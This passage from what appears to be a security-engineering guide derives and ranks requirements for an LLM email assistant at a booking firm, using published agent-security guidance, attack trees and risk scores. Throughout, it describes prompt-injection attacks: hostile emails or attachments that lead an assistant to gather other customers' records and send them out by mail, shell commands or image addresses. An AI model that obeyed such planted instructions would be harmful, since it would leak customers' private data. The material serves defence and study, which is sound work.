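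## Requirements from official guidance, published lists and language models

The booking firm's team has so far derived its requirements from its own data flows, decisions and interviews, which is slow. Government agencies and industry groups have already published long lists of recommendations for AI agents that address many of the same problems, and a language model can write another list in a minute. The team can borrow from both, but a requirement that suited one system may depend on an assumption that is false for another.

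### Reusing requirements

*Security Requirements Reusability and the SQUARE Methodology* (Christian, 2010) proposed a version of SQUARE in which teams reuse existing security requirements. Nancy Mead, SQUARE's principal investigator, supervised the work. The full procedure could take two to three months on a large project. Christian argues that teams repeat much of this effort because many systems face similar threats and counter them in standard ways. A team that picks requirements from a collection saves the work of writing and inspecting them, and needs less security expertise.

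Five of the six steps in Christian's procedure offer something to reuse, such as definitions, threat models or the requirements themselves. The exception is ranking, because the same requirement can be vital in one setting and minor in another. Christian expected no immediate savings, because somebody first has to build the collection of reusable material, and had not yet tried the procedure on a real project.

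To be reusable, a requirement must not name a particular component or prescribe a mechanism. For example, Christian rewrites a rule about authenticating users at a control panel to require "strong authentication measures" at all of a system's entrance points. The rewritten rule assumes that anyone who can influence the system has to log in. If the team applies it to the owner's login, the booking assistant passes even though a stranger's email still reaches the model. Testers also can't measure whether authentication is "strong" because the rule doesn't define the word.

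Applying Christian's own criteria would reveal that last problem, because they define any property that nobody can verify as a goal rather than a requirement. For example, staying available 99% of the time during denial-of-service attacks is a goal, since somebody would first have to define a successful attack. A tester can time a recovery, so recovering from any attack or failure in less than a minute is a requirement.

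### Sorting the published lists

This distinction helps in reading three recent publications on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026, with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as co-authors. Two of its examples of excessive permissions resemble the booking firm's situation: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

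OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published *Agentic AI* in 2025. The document describes 17 threats and groups its countermeasures into six "playbooks". One of its worked examples is a co-pilot connected to a user's mail, files, calendar and customer records. The third publication, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. In its main example, an email from an unknown sender makes an agent collect sensitive messages and forward them.

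The table sorts some of their statements and shows what the booking firm could make of each.

| Kind | Published statement | Source | Version for the booking firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An agent has only the privileges its task requires | Australian Signals Directorate | For a request about one booking, the application shall give the model only that booking and the free slots. |
| Goal | People can trace what the agent did | OWASP | For each sent message and calendar change, the log shall list every email and event that the task had loaded. |
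| Checkable requirement | Designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval | Australian Signals Directorate | No tool shall let the model change the list of calls that need approval. |
| Checkable requirement | The agent cannot write to the logs | Australian Signals Directorate | As published |
| Checkable requirement | The agent sends mail only to approved recipients | Frontier Model Forum | The application shall hold any message to an address outside the booking record until the owner approves it. |
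| Checkable requirement | The agent does not automatically open web addresses that are not publicly indexed | Frontier Model Forum | As published, if the firm keeps the web tool |
| Checkable requirement | Every update to memory has a recorded source | OWASP | No saved note shall come from a customer's message. |
| Too vague to test | The agent considers how far to trust each data source | Australian Signals Directorate | None, because the application has to enforce the difference |
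| Too vague to test | The system interprets intent correctly before it acts | Australian Signals Directorate | None, until the owner defines requests such as "deal with my inbox" |
| Too vague to test | The agent limits notifications to prevent overload | OWASP | On the past month's mail, the assistant shall average no more than ten approval requests a day. |

The rule about web addresses works because an address that contains a customer's phone number is unlikely to be in any public index. But an attacker with several indexed pages could still get the number by having the assistant open them in an order that spells it out.

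Many of the other recommendations are mechanisms. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends prompt injection filters and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. Christian advises stakeholders who struggle to choose requirements to start from a familiar mechanism and trace it back to the requirement it serves. For the booking firm, a filter serves the requirement that no booking may reach anyone except its customer and the firm.

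The team must also consider who can carry out a recommendation. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers, third parties such as websites, and users. Only a developer can train a model to give the user's instructions priority over a stranger's. The booking firm can restrict recipients and use the advice meant for developers to write questions for its supplier.

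### Where the lists disagree and what they leave out

A long list of threats may cover only a few entry points. OWASP's co-pilot example covers 11 of the 17 threats, and eight of those 11 start with an indirect prompt injection. The labels for these eight describe different effects, such as a poisoned memory, a corrupted customer record or a payment to the wrong account. This helps a team think of harms, but a team that has checked all eight may have examined only one entry point.

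The example also omits OWASP's own threats of overloading the system and overwhelming the human reviewer, and no attacker in it deletes an appointment. A booking firm that copied the list would prepare for stolen data and false invoices, but not for deleted appointments or an owner who has stopped reading approval requests.

The three publications give different advice on approval. OWASP suggests approving low-risk actions automatically and using trust scores to decide what people review first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want designers or operators to decide when approval is necessary, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that approval requests create an illusion of oversight when users passively click through them. These positions conflict if the trust score comes from a model that has read the attacker's email, because the attacker may be able to influence the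 score. They are compatible if fixed code defines which actions are low-risk, such as sending the firm's template confirmations.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If followed strictly, this advice could rule out the booking assistant, since an appointment time is sensitive for a customer who is avoiding a former partner. The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility but set no threshold, so the firm has to decide what counts as low risk. They also suggest considering simpler alternatives to an agent, which for this firm again suggests an online form.

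The most serious omission is a rule that one customer's data must never reach another (R2), which the firm had to derive from its own analysis. The guidance says a calendar bot should see only the requesting user's meetings. In the booking firm, the requesting user is the owner, who may see every appointment, so an assistant could follow this advice and still tell Maria when Tom is coming. OWASP's advice on isolating sessions likewise separates one user from another. The lists would have helped more with the other two rules. Limiting mail to approved recipients is close to R1, and the agencies' call for approval before deleting critical records becomes R3 once the firm decides that appointments are critical.

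### The IETF draft on agent security

*Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual submission and has no formal standing as a standard. The current version, 02, dates from 21 October 2026 and expires on 24 April 2027.

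Most of the draft is about identity. It covers how an agent obtains a credential, registers, finds other agents and proves to another organisation that it may use a service. These problems matter to companies whose agents call one another, but they have little to do with a hostile email, which works by getting the assistant to act with its owner's valid credentials.

The draft mentions prompt injection once, in a short section on secrets such as passwords and keys. Only that section uses the IETF's formal requirement words, such as MUST and SHOULD. These words have their defined meanings only in capitals, and Ni and colleagues write most of their rules in lower case. The three formal requirements are that agents SHOULD have no direct access to secrets, SHOULD rely on the platform's existing tools for managing them, and SHOULD receive only temporary access tokens or signed messages through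 a trusted intermediary. SHOULD permits exceptions for good reasons.

The booking firm can apply this section by having a tester search everything the model received during a task for the mail account's password or key. The assistant fails if either is there. Login codes in the inbox are secrets too, which is another reason to exclude them from the assistant's searches. Under the draft's principle of "downscoping", access rights shrink as work passes from one component to the next, so a session that handles Maria's request could receive a token that opens only her booking.

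### Legal duties towards correspondents

The law covers some of the people the technical lists omit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal or household activities, so it treats a private person's mailbox differently from a firm's. A booking firm in the EU is responsible for its customers' personal data even if another company runs the assistant, and it needs a contract that requires that company to follow the firm's instructions.

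Under the GDPR, the firm may collect personal data only for specified purposes, may use no more than those purposes require, and must protect it in proportion to the risk. It must also tell people how it uses their data. These can include people whose details appear in somebody else's message, such as a customer's sister, unless informing them would take disproportionate effort. If the message says that the sister is ill, stricter rules for health data also apply.

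Most of these duties are goals in Christian's sense. The firm's limit of one booking per request makes "no more than necessary" testable. If the assistant leaks data, the firm may have to notify the regulator and the people affected, so it needs a log of whose details went where.

The EU AI Act adds less for this firm. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A matching requirement could be *every message the assistant sends without the owner's review shall state that an AI system sent it.* It is less clear whether the duty covers a draft that the owner has read and approved. The Act's detailed cybersecurity obligations apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to the most powerful general-purpose models. Answering mail about appointments is not a listed high-risk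 use, so the firm can't expect guidance on prompt injection from the Act.

### One brief, five language models

Language models can produce requirements for a particular system, which no published list can do. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) tested this on a cyber range, a simulated environment for security training and experiments. They gave five models the same brief, which contained seven security objectives, the needs of eight stakeholder groups and a description of the range's nine-layer design. Each model answered a single query in April 2026 and had to cite the objectives or needs behind each requirement and suggest a way to verify it.

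The models produced 84 requirements, which the researchers merged by hand into 27. They treated two requirements as duplicates if both served the same security purpose, kept the more precise wording, and split requirements that combined several concerns.

| Model | Requirements proposed | In the final list from this model alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | Security alerts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | Identities for services, storage of secrets, session time-outs, software patching |
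| Sonar | 20 | Realistic exercises, usability, protection of participants, control of exercises |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 10 | None |

All five models listed the same nine core controls, including encryption, authentication and monitoring. The brief explains much of this agreement, which Takaronis and colleagues describe as strong convergence, because each control corresponds to one of the seven objectives given to every model. For example, one objective was to preserve the confidentiality and integrity of the platform's data, and all five models listed confidentiality and integrity. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that these are the right requirements and no evidence that the list is complete.

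The nine requirements that only one model produced are more informative. Without Gemini, the final list of 27 would have lacked four requirements, and without Sonar it would have lacked four others. A sixth model might have added more, but the study gives no way to estimate how many.

During the merging, the researchers also discarded an important requirement on availability, generated by Kimi, because the brief contained no matching objective. This rule kept every requirement traceable, but it also prevented the final list from correcting omissions in the brief. If the booking firm's brief mentioned only the privacy of customers' data, the same rule would remove a model's suggestion to protect the calendar from erasure. When a sensible suggestion matches no stated objective, the team should check whether an objective is missing.

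Five security experts then rated all 27 requirements, giving 135 ratings for each criterion.

| Criterion | Share of ratings that said yes |
|---|---|
| Necessary | 98.5% |
| Clear | 87.4% |
| Complete | 85.2% |
| Feasible | 78.5% |
| Testable | 44.4% |
| Should be rejected | 0.7% |

The experts rated the requirements but did not correct them, so the study doesn't show how much rewriting the list needed. They also judged completeness one requirement at a time, so their ratings don't show what was missing from the list as a whole. The researchers did not compare the list with one written by people without a model, though they plan to compare their approach with established methods.

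The low score for testability matters most to a team that wants requirements it can check. The wording is partly responsible. For example, the integrity requirement calls for cryptographic protection "where appropriate", and a tester can't know where that is. The merging may also have reduced testability, because the researchers replaced specific verification methods, such as protocol analysis and isolation testing, with broad ones such as configuration review.

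The booking firm could give each model a different brief. One model could receive the list of entry points, another the point of view of a customer with a dangerous former partner, and a third only the tools and what each can change. The team could also ask for a concrete test with every requirement, including the message that arrives and the result that counts as a failure. Nobody has shown that this finds more requirements, but different briefs would make the models less likely to agree merely because they had read the same objectives.

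### Tools that model threats automatically

Two other projects use language models one step earlier, to find threats from which a team can derive requirements. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) propose a tool that would draw on a company's design documents and earlier threat models, and update its analysis whenever the system changed. In a much simpler early trial, they described a small application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and asked for a threat model. The reply gave them a choice of analysing the whole system or one component, and a choice of which published framework to follow.

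Jedrzejewski and colleagues found this encouraging, but they did not report how many threats were found or missed. The language model was already old at the time, so the trial is weak evidence of what current models can do. Their discussion of measurement is more useful. They point out that no agreed benchmark exists for the quality of a threat model, and they had only begun to select metrics with a small group of security researchers.

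*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype that adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. This category would help an analyst who might otherwise overlook the risk of a model following instructions in an email. In the prototype, three models that can read images examine a diagram of the system and list the threats to it, and another language model combines their answers.

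The researchers trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with threats already labelled. They measured training time, memory use and loss (the gap between a model's output and the expected answer). Loss was consistently higher on diagrams held back from training, which they acknowledge as a sign of overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely. They also compared answers from before and after training. In one diagram, a model found only a prompt injection before training, but afterwards also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use.

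Bandara and colleagues call the results accurate, but they report no score against experts' threat models. Combining three models does not replace that comparison, since all three were trained on the same kind of generated answers and may omit the same threats. The tool also depends on the diagram. If the booking firm's diagram does not show that customers can type free text into the booking form, the models lack the information to identify the booking records as an entry point.

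The firm can run a small test before relying on such a tool. It already knows several attacks on its assistant, including the calendar invitation and the false change of address. It can give the tool a diagram that shows the relevant data flows but doesn't name those attacks, then count how many the tool finds. A tool that misses the calendar invitation has probably also missed attacks the firm doesn't know about.

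## Ranking requirements by risk

The booking firm can't meet all its security requirements at once, so it has to decide which come first. Security teams usually estimate how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do, then start with the attacks that score high on both. For a mail assistant, likelihood differs little between attacks, because almost anyone with the firm's address can attempt all of them. In the Gemini study by Nassi and colleagues, 13 of the 14 attacks had the same likelihood score.

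An attack that rarely works can still be a serious risk, because email costs almost nothing to send. If one hostile message in 50 works and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The firm can rank requirements more usefully by asking how much each harm matters to the people it would affect, and whether the requirement would prevent it.

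### Comparing requirements in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the early 1970s, turns judgements of importance into numbers by having people compare two items at a time. *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1991) bases it on three principles: breaking a decision into levels, comparing the items within each level, and combining the results into priorities. *An Analytical Approach to Cost-Effective, Risk-Based Budgeting for Federal Information System Security* (Lippiatt and Fuller, 2007) recommends the process to US government agencies choosing between security investments.

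Each comparison gets a number from 1 to 9. A 1 means the two items are equally important. A 3 means the first is moderately more important, a 5 strongly, a 7 very strongly and a 9 extremely. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if R1 scores 5 against R3, then R3 scores 1/5 against R1.

Suppose the owner compares the firm's three requirements: the assistant must get confirmation before text from outsiders can cause it to send mail to a new recipient (R1), it must not let one customer's data reach another customer (R2), and it must not delete events unless the owner asks (R3). The owner considers R1 twice as important as R2 and five times as important as R3, and R2 three times as important as R3. These answers are illustrative, and another owner might give quite different ones.

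| | R1 | R2 | R3 | Product of the row | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.15 | 0.58 |
| R2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| R3 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 3.33 | 9 | | 3.70 | 1 |

To find the weights, the team multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root of the product, and divides that root by the sum of the cube roots for all the rows. With *n* items, it takes the *n*th root instead. For three items, this method gives the same result as the principal eigenvector, which Saaty considers essential for deriving priorities, but for larger tables it only approximates that result.

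The owner's answers don't quite fit together. If R1 is twice as important as R2, and R2 three times as important as R3, then R1 should be six times as important as R3, not five. A consistency check measures whether such gaps matter:

1. Multiply each column's sum by the weight of its requirement and add the results. With unrounded weights, 0.58 × 1.7 + 0.31 × 3.33 + 0.11 × 9 comes to 3.004. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of requirements.
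2. Subtract 3 and divide by 2, which is the number of requirements minus one. The result, 0.002, is the consistency index.
3. Divide this by 0.58, the corresponding index for random answers about three items. The consistency ratio is 0.003.

Lippiatt and Fuller treat a ratio of up to 0.10 as highly consistent and one between 0.10 and 0.15 as acceptable but worth a review. Above 0.15, people should reconsider their answers. If the owner had called R1 and R3 equally important and kept the other two answers the same, the ratio would have been 0.32. The team should then ask the owner about the comparisons, because the owner might have been thinking of a leaked phone number during one and an empty Saturday during another.

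A customer who is avoiding a former partner might rank the requirements differently from the owner and put R2 first, because the partner could pose as another customer. If this customer considers R2 twice as important as R1 and seven times as important as R3, and R1 four times as important as R3, the weights are 0.32 for R1, 0.60 for R2 and 0.08 for R3. Lippiatt and Fuller allow a team to average several people's rankings. A simple average of the owner's and the customer's weights gives 0.45 for R1 and 0.46 for R2. These nearly equal weights hide the fact that the owner puts R1 first and the customer puts R2 first, so the firm should look at both rankings before it averages them.

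The number of comparisons grows quickly with the length of the list. Mead and colleagues report that stakeholders in one SQUARE trial compared nine requirements in pairs, which took 36 comparisons for value and another 36 for cost. The student team plotted value against cost and sorted the requirements into high, medium and low priority. The stakeholders valued both the ranking and the discussions that the comparisons started.

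The comparison table from that trial also shows how easily people contradict themselves. The stakeholders ranked requirement 4 above requirement 7, 7 above 8, and 8 above 4. The table's consistency ratio is about 0.17 (using a random index of 1.45 for nine items), so by Lippiatt and Fuller's thresholds the stakeholders should have reviewed their answers.

Even consistent weights measure only how much people want a requirement's intended result. The owner gave R1 more than half the total weight, but the team can't infer from that whether R1 alone would stop a leak.

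### Attack trees

An attack tree helps with that question. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are the steps and alternatives that lead to it. The attacker needs only one of the alternatives at an "or" branch but must complete every step at an "and" branch. The anti-goal tree from van Lamsweerde's method has the same structure.

In the SQUARE trials, one student team compared its attack trees with its misuse cases to look for gaps in either. Mead and colleagues suggest that two teams could prepare the trees and misuse cases independently, which would make the comparison a better test. They also found that other projects could reuse many of the trees.

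A team can work out the likelihood at the top of an attack tree from the likelihoods at the bottom. If the attacker can choose between several steps, the team takes the highest likelihood, since a sensible attacker uses the easiest one. If the attacker must complete all of them, the team takes the lowest, because the hardest step limits the whole attack.

### From data flows to a risk score

*MATRA* applies these rules to AI agents in four steps.

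1. The team draws the system's data flows and lists its assets, as the booking firm has already done.
2. For each asset, the team asks stakeholders what the impact on the business would be if a particular attacker, or an accident, damaged its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low impact means limited losses and a quick recovery. Moderate impact means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes extra resources. High impact means major disruption or loss, possibly for good. The team turns the answers into scenarios, such as "a customer obtains other customers' records".
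3. The team builds a tree for each scenario. Below the scenario are the objectives, all of which the attacker has to achieve. Each objective has techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, and each technique has vectors, which are the specific ways to use it in this system, such as hidden text in a support email.
4. The team rates each vector's likelihood as Low, Moderate or High, and combines the ratings.

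Two judgements go into a vector's rating. The first compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. The second estimates how often the vector would still succeed against the existing controls. The scenario's likelihood then follows from the rules for "or" and "and":

```
scenario likelihood = the lowest, across all objectives, of
                      (the highest likelihood among that objective's vectors)
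```

A table combines this likelihood with the impact to give a score from 1 to 9.

| | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Moderate likelihood | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Low likelihood | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the impact is High, no control that only makes the attack harder can bring the score below 3.

### A customer who wants other customers' records

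The main example in *MATRA* closely resembles the booking firm. A developer runs an online booking platform alone and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on the developer's computer, browse the web, send messages and store memories. The developer instructs it through Telegram. It reads and answers customers' support email and can query the database of bookings, invoices and personal details.

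The analysis identifies nine harmful scenarios and rates eight of them as High impact. With only three grades, impact distinguishes the scenarios little better than likelihood does. They differ more in how controls affect them.

In the scenario that the paper follows in detail, a malicious customer with little technical skill sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The attacker wants to redirect the model and get other customers' records out. The assistant could email the records or run a command that sends them to a web server. It could also put them in the address of an image in its Telegram reply, and the app would fetch the image automatically.

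By default, nothing blocks any of these routes. The developer could turn on OpenClaw's sandbox, an isolated environment in which commands have no network access. That would block the first route, but the mail tool and the Telegram app run outside the sandbox. The paper therefore adds a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites suspicious addresses in the assistant's replies.

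| | No controls | Sandbox only | Sandbox, recipient list and output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective 1: the email redirects the model | High | High | High |
| Objective 2, by a command | High | Low | Low |
| Objective 2, by email | High | High | Low |
| Objective 2, by an image address | High | High | Low |
| Highest likelihood for objective 2 | High | High | Low |
| Lowest likelihood across both objectives | High | High | Low |
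| Risk, with High impact | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The first row never changes, because the assistant has to read customers' mail. All of the reduction comes from limiting what a misled model can do.

The final score also depends on whether the list of permitted recipients includes customers. If it does, the attacker can still receive the stolen records, and the risk is 9 again. If it doesn't, a person has to send or approve the replies. The browser may be another gap, since it also runs outside the sandbox and neither the recipient list nor a filter on chat replies covers it.

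### Controls that work only together

*MATRA* concludes from this case that no single control is enough. The tree supports a stronger conclusion, which the paper does not draw. With only one or two of the three controls, the risk stays at 9 because the attacker still has an easy way out. A team that scored its requirements one by one would either reject all three or credit the whole reduction to whichever it added last.

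The team should therefore rank sets of requirements. For the theft of a week's bookings, the firm's tree lists three objectives for the attacker: to mislead the model, to have it read other customers' bookings, and to get those bookings out of the system. The firm can do little to prevent the first, but it has a set of controls against each of the other two.

| Set | Controls, all of which the set needs |
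|---|---|
| Limit what a task can read | The records tool returns only the sender's booking. The calendar tool shows free times without names. Each task receives only one customer's messages. |
| Close the ways out | New recipients need the owner's confirmation (R1). Replies outside the fixed wording need approval. Shared events need approval. The assistant opens no web pages during booking tasks. The owner's mail program loads no outside images in the assistant's summaries. |

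Either complete set reduces the risk from 9 to 3 if its controls work. If a firm builds two controls from the first set and four from the second, it has most of the controls but the risk stays at 9, because the attacker can still read the bookings through the one open tool and send them out by the one open route. R1, which the owner weighted highest, is one of five controls in the second set and doesn't lower the score on its own.

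This all-or-nothing result comes partly from the three-grade scale, which rates all the routes out as equally easy. On a finer scale, closing the easiest route would lower the likelihood to that of the next easiest. The result also assumes that the attacker will use any open route. An attacker who sends one fixed message might try only the route the firm has closed, although a single message can name several routes.

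*MATRA* recommends that teams consider the whole attack surface as well as the easiest path, so that they notice when several comparable routes remain open. When teams assess the whole surface, closing one of three routes counts as progress. This is useful for tracking a set of requirements that the firm is still building, as long as nobody assumes that partial progress means the assistant is protected.

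### A faulty update without an attacker

The same method covers accidents. In another case from *MATRA*, the developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The model writes a valid database command but leaves out the unpaid condition, so the command cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the sales reports are wrong.

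This harm occurs only if the model makes a mistake and the database accepts it. The paper rates the likelihood of the first as Moderate, because models make such mistakes even when no one tries to cause them, and the second as High, because the assistant has unrestricted access. The lower rating sets the overall likelihood, and Moderate likelihood with High impact gives a risk of 6. If the assistant's database account is read-only, the second rating falls to Low and the risk falls to 3. The sandbox doesn't reduce this risk, because the assistant must reach the database to do its job.

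The read-only account is enough on its own to protect against a faulty update, but it doesn't stop the malicious customer, who only needs to read the records. The recipient list doesn't protect against a faulty update. A firm that considered only attackers would probably rank the read-only account too low.

The score of 6 is less certain than it looks because it depends on two choices in the paper's method. First, the paper's impact table rates accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High, and the method uses the higher rating for the scenario. With Moderate impact, the accident would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only account. Second, the paper caps the likelihood of an accidental mistake at its underlying probability. Without the cap, its ordinary table for combining ratings would make the likelihood High and the risk 9. The read-only account helps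 under any of these choices, but the choice affects where the accident falls in a longer ranking.

The control also has a drawback, because an assistant with a read-only account can't cancel bookings. The paper mentions an alternative in which the database holds each change until a person confirms it. The booking firm's delegation policy already requires similar approval for calendar changes.

### Two studies of a healthcare assistant

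Two 2026 studies apply similar trees to an assistant that answers patients and clinicians, consults health records and calls outside tools. The same two researchers wrote both studies but obtained the likelihoods differently in each.

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) rated the likelihood of each attack path themselves, from 1 to 5, considering how much technical effort and knowledge of medical procedures it requires. They gave each risk the likelihood of its most plausible path and multiplied that by an impact score from 1 to 5.

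| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted advice on medication | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised medical procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Impact almost completely determines this order. Likelihood separates only the two risks with an impact of 4. Corrupting medication advice is more likely than triggering an unauthorised procedure because the attacker only has to mislead the model, while triggering a procedure usually also requires getting past the software that routes tasks. Likelihood can therefore still help rank risks when one attack needs an extra step.

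The risk most similar to a breach of R2 is at the bottom of the table. The booking firm shouldn't copy that ranking, because the impact scale measures harm to patients' treatment, and the researchers treat leaks of health records as a separate goal.

The second study adds defences to the tree, which makes it an attack–defence tree. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, took their likelihoods from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to rate known flaws in software. For each step of an attack, they looked for a published flaw that resembled it and borrowed its exploitability score:

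E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors reflect how close the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what access the attacker needs beforehand (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). An attack that works over the internet, is simple and needs neither an account nor a user's help scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. Adding the study's impact score of 3.60 and rounding up gives 7.5.

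Thirteen of the 15 attack branches in the study's three trees scored 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores match because they gave every goal the same level of impact and because most of the attacks work over the network without special access. They consider the change in a score after adding defences more informative than the score itself.

The analysis treats prompt injection as two stages. The attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, through a stolen login, an infected computer, a malicious authorised user, a stolen access key or an intercepted connection. The attacker then delivers the hostile text. The harder stage determines how exploitable the whole path is.

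| Defences | Exploitability | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect against all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and mark the text that reaches the model | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect against all five ways in, and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Here a single defence reduces the score because the infected computer was the easiest of the five ways in. In the OpenClaw case it did not, because the ways out were equally easy.

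The best results in this table would not apply to the booking firm. A stranger who sends the firm an email needs no stolen login or infected computer, so the first stage stays at 3.89 however well the firm protects its accounts. Only second-stage defences would lower the firm's score. By the study's formula, cleaning and marking the text would lower it to 5.9, and adding approval would lower it to 5.3.

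Even 5.9 may be too low, because Nagaraja and Bahsi assume, without testing it, that cleaning and marking the text changes the attack from simple to complex. Ye and colleagues' results on tags are a reason to doubt that assumption.

### How far to trust the scores

Critics most often object that such scores are experts' guesses. *MATRA* acknowledges that its likelihoods are judgements. It uses coarse grades to avoid false precision and records a rating for every point in the tree so that others can challenge the ratings. It also suggests improving them with results from attack tests or operating logs. Nagaraja and Bahsi had not yet validated the scores in their first study with healthcare and security experts.

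Borrowing scores from published flaws still involves guesswork, since somebody has to decide which flaw a new kind of attack resembles. Nagaraja and Bahsi adapted the ratings of a similar flaw when they found no close match. They found no official score for one attack, which floods the model with requests, so they derived their own.

Some of these guesses hardly affect the ranking. Every email attack on the booking assistant starts by misleading the model, so changing that rating from High to Moderate would lower the scores of 9 to 6 but leave the attacks in the same order. A wrong guess about a control is more serious, because it can make an incomplete set look complete. The firm should spend its limited testing time on controls, for example by checking whether the calendar tool returns no names.

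Coarse scales also hide differences in the size of a harm. A leak of one appointment and a leak of the whole customer list could both count as High impact. Pairwise comparison can separate them, so it complements the tree. The team can use the tree to find which sets of controls work, and ask stakeholders to compare the harms those sets prevent.

Taking the highest and lowest ratings can also misstate the risk when an attack has several routes or steps. Suppose an attacker can try three routes for getting data out, each with an independent 30% chance of success. At least one will work 66% of the time, but the rule gives only the rating of the best single route. *MATRA* acknowledges that its rule may underestimate risk in such cases. The rule can also overestimate risk. If an attack needs two independent steps that each succeed half the time, it works only a quarter of the time, but the rule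 gives it the likelihood of one step.

For the same reason, adding a second layer of defence doesn't improve the score. Once the booking firm has limited what a task can read, closing the ways out leaves the risk at 3. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage because it discourages teams from adding two defences for the same reduction in risk. That is reasonable if the first layer works as rated. If its rating is a guess, the second layer protects against that guess being wrong, and the team should record this purpose even though the score doesn't change.

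The wording of the impact question also affects the ranking. The question in *MATRA* is about harm to the business, and the paper leaves privacy risk analysis to other methods, so the booking firm should ask the question again about harm to its customers and use the higher answer.

### What each set costs the owner

Ranking requirements by risk alone would favour an assistant that does nothing. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore give every defence a cost level from 1 to 4, which covers engineering work, new infrastructure, daily operation and the burden on users. They put human approval at level 4 because people have to keep doing it.

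Owners may also approve actions they did not request, as Yan's participants often did, so a team should probably rate the likelihood of failure as Moderate, not Low, for a control that depends on the owner's approval. The table shows how this changes the booking firm's scores. The impact of losing Saturday's appointments is Moderate, assuming the firm can restore a deleted calendar from a backup.

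| Set | Harm | Risk now | Risk if the owner checks every request | Risk if the owner often approves without checking | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what a task can read (three controls) | A stranger obtains the week's bookings | 9 | 3 | 3 | Questions about several customers need a separate task that loads no mail |
| Close the ways out (five controls) | The same | 9 | 3 | 6 | Time spent on approvals, and web searches during booking tasks |
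| R3 (one control) | Saturday's appointments disappear | 6 | 2 | 4 | Time spent on approving each deletion |

The limits on reading rank highest because ordinary code enforces them and they require no daily effort from the owner. They also help with R2, since the assistant can't tell Maria about Tom's appointment if it has never seen Tom's booking. But the differences between the scores are only a rough guide. A 9 isn't three times as bad as a 3, so the team shouldn't divide the points by the cost and build whatever has the highest ratio.

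The order also depends on how much the firm can build. If it has time for only one control, it should choose R3, because a single limit on reading would leave the risk of a leak at 9. If it has time for three, it should build all the limits on reading and add R3 next. Before starting, it should ask its supplier whether the application can give the model one customer's messages at a time. If the application can't, the limits on reading will stay incomplete, and the firm would do better to start with controls on how data can leave, or to keep the assistant away from customers' mail until the supplier can provide the missing control.

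## Writing requirements that can be tested

The booking firm's ranking assumed that each control works as rated. How a tester can check this depends on whether ordinary code or the model has to meet the requirement. Code can enforce some requirements on every tool call. For example, the application can hold any outgoing email whose address isn't on a list of permitted recipients. Other requirements depend on the model's behaviour, such as a requirement that summaries shall not repeat a stranger's false claim as fact. No check on a tool call can guarantee that, so the team has to measure how often the assistant meets the requirement.

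A rule in the model's prompt is behavioural, however strict its wording. It is easy to mistake for an enforced rule because the assistant usually follows it.

### An inbox deleted against instructions

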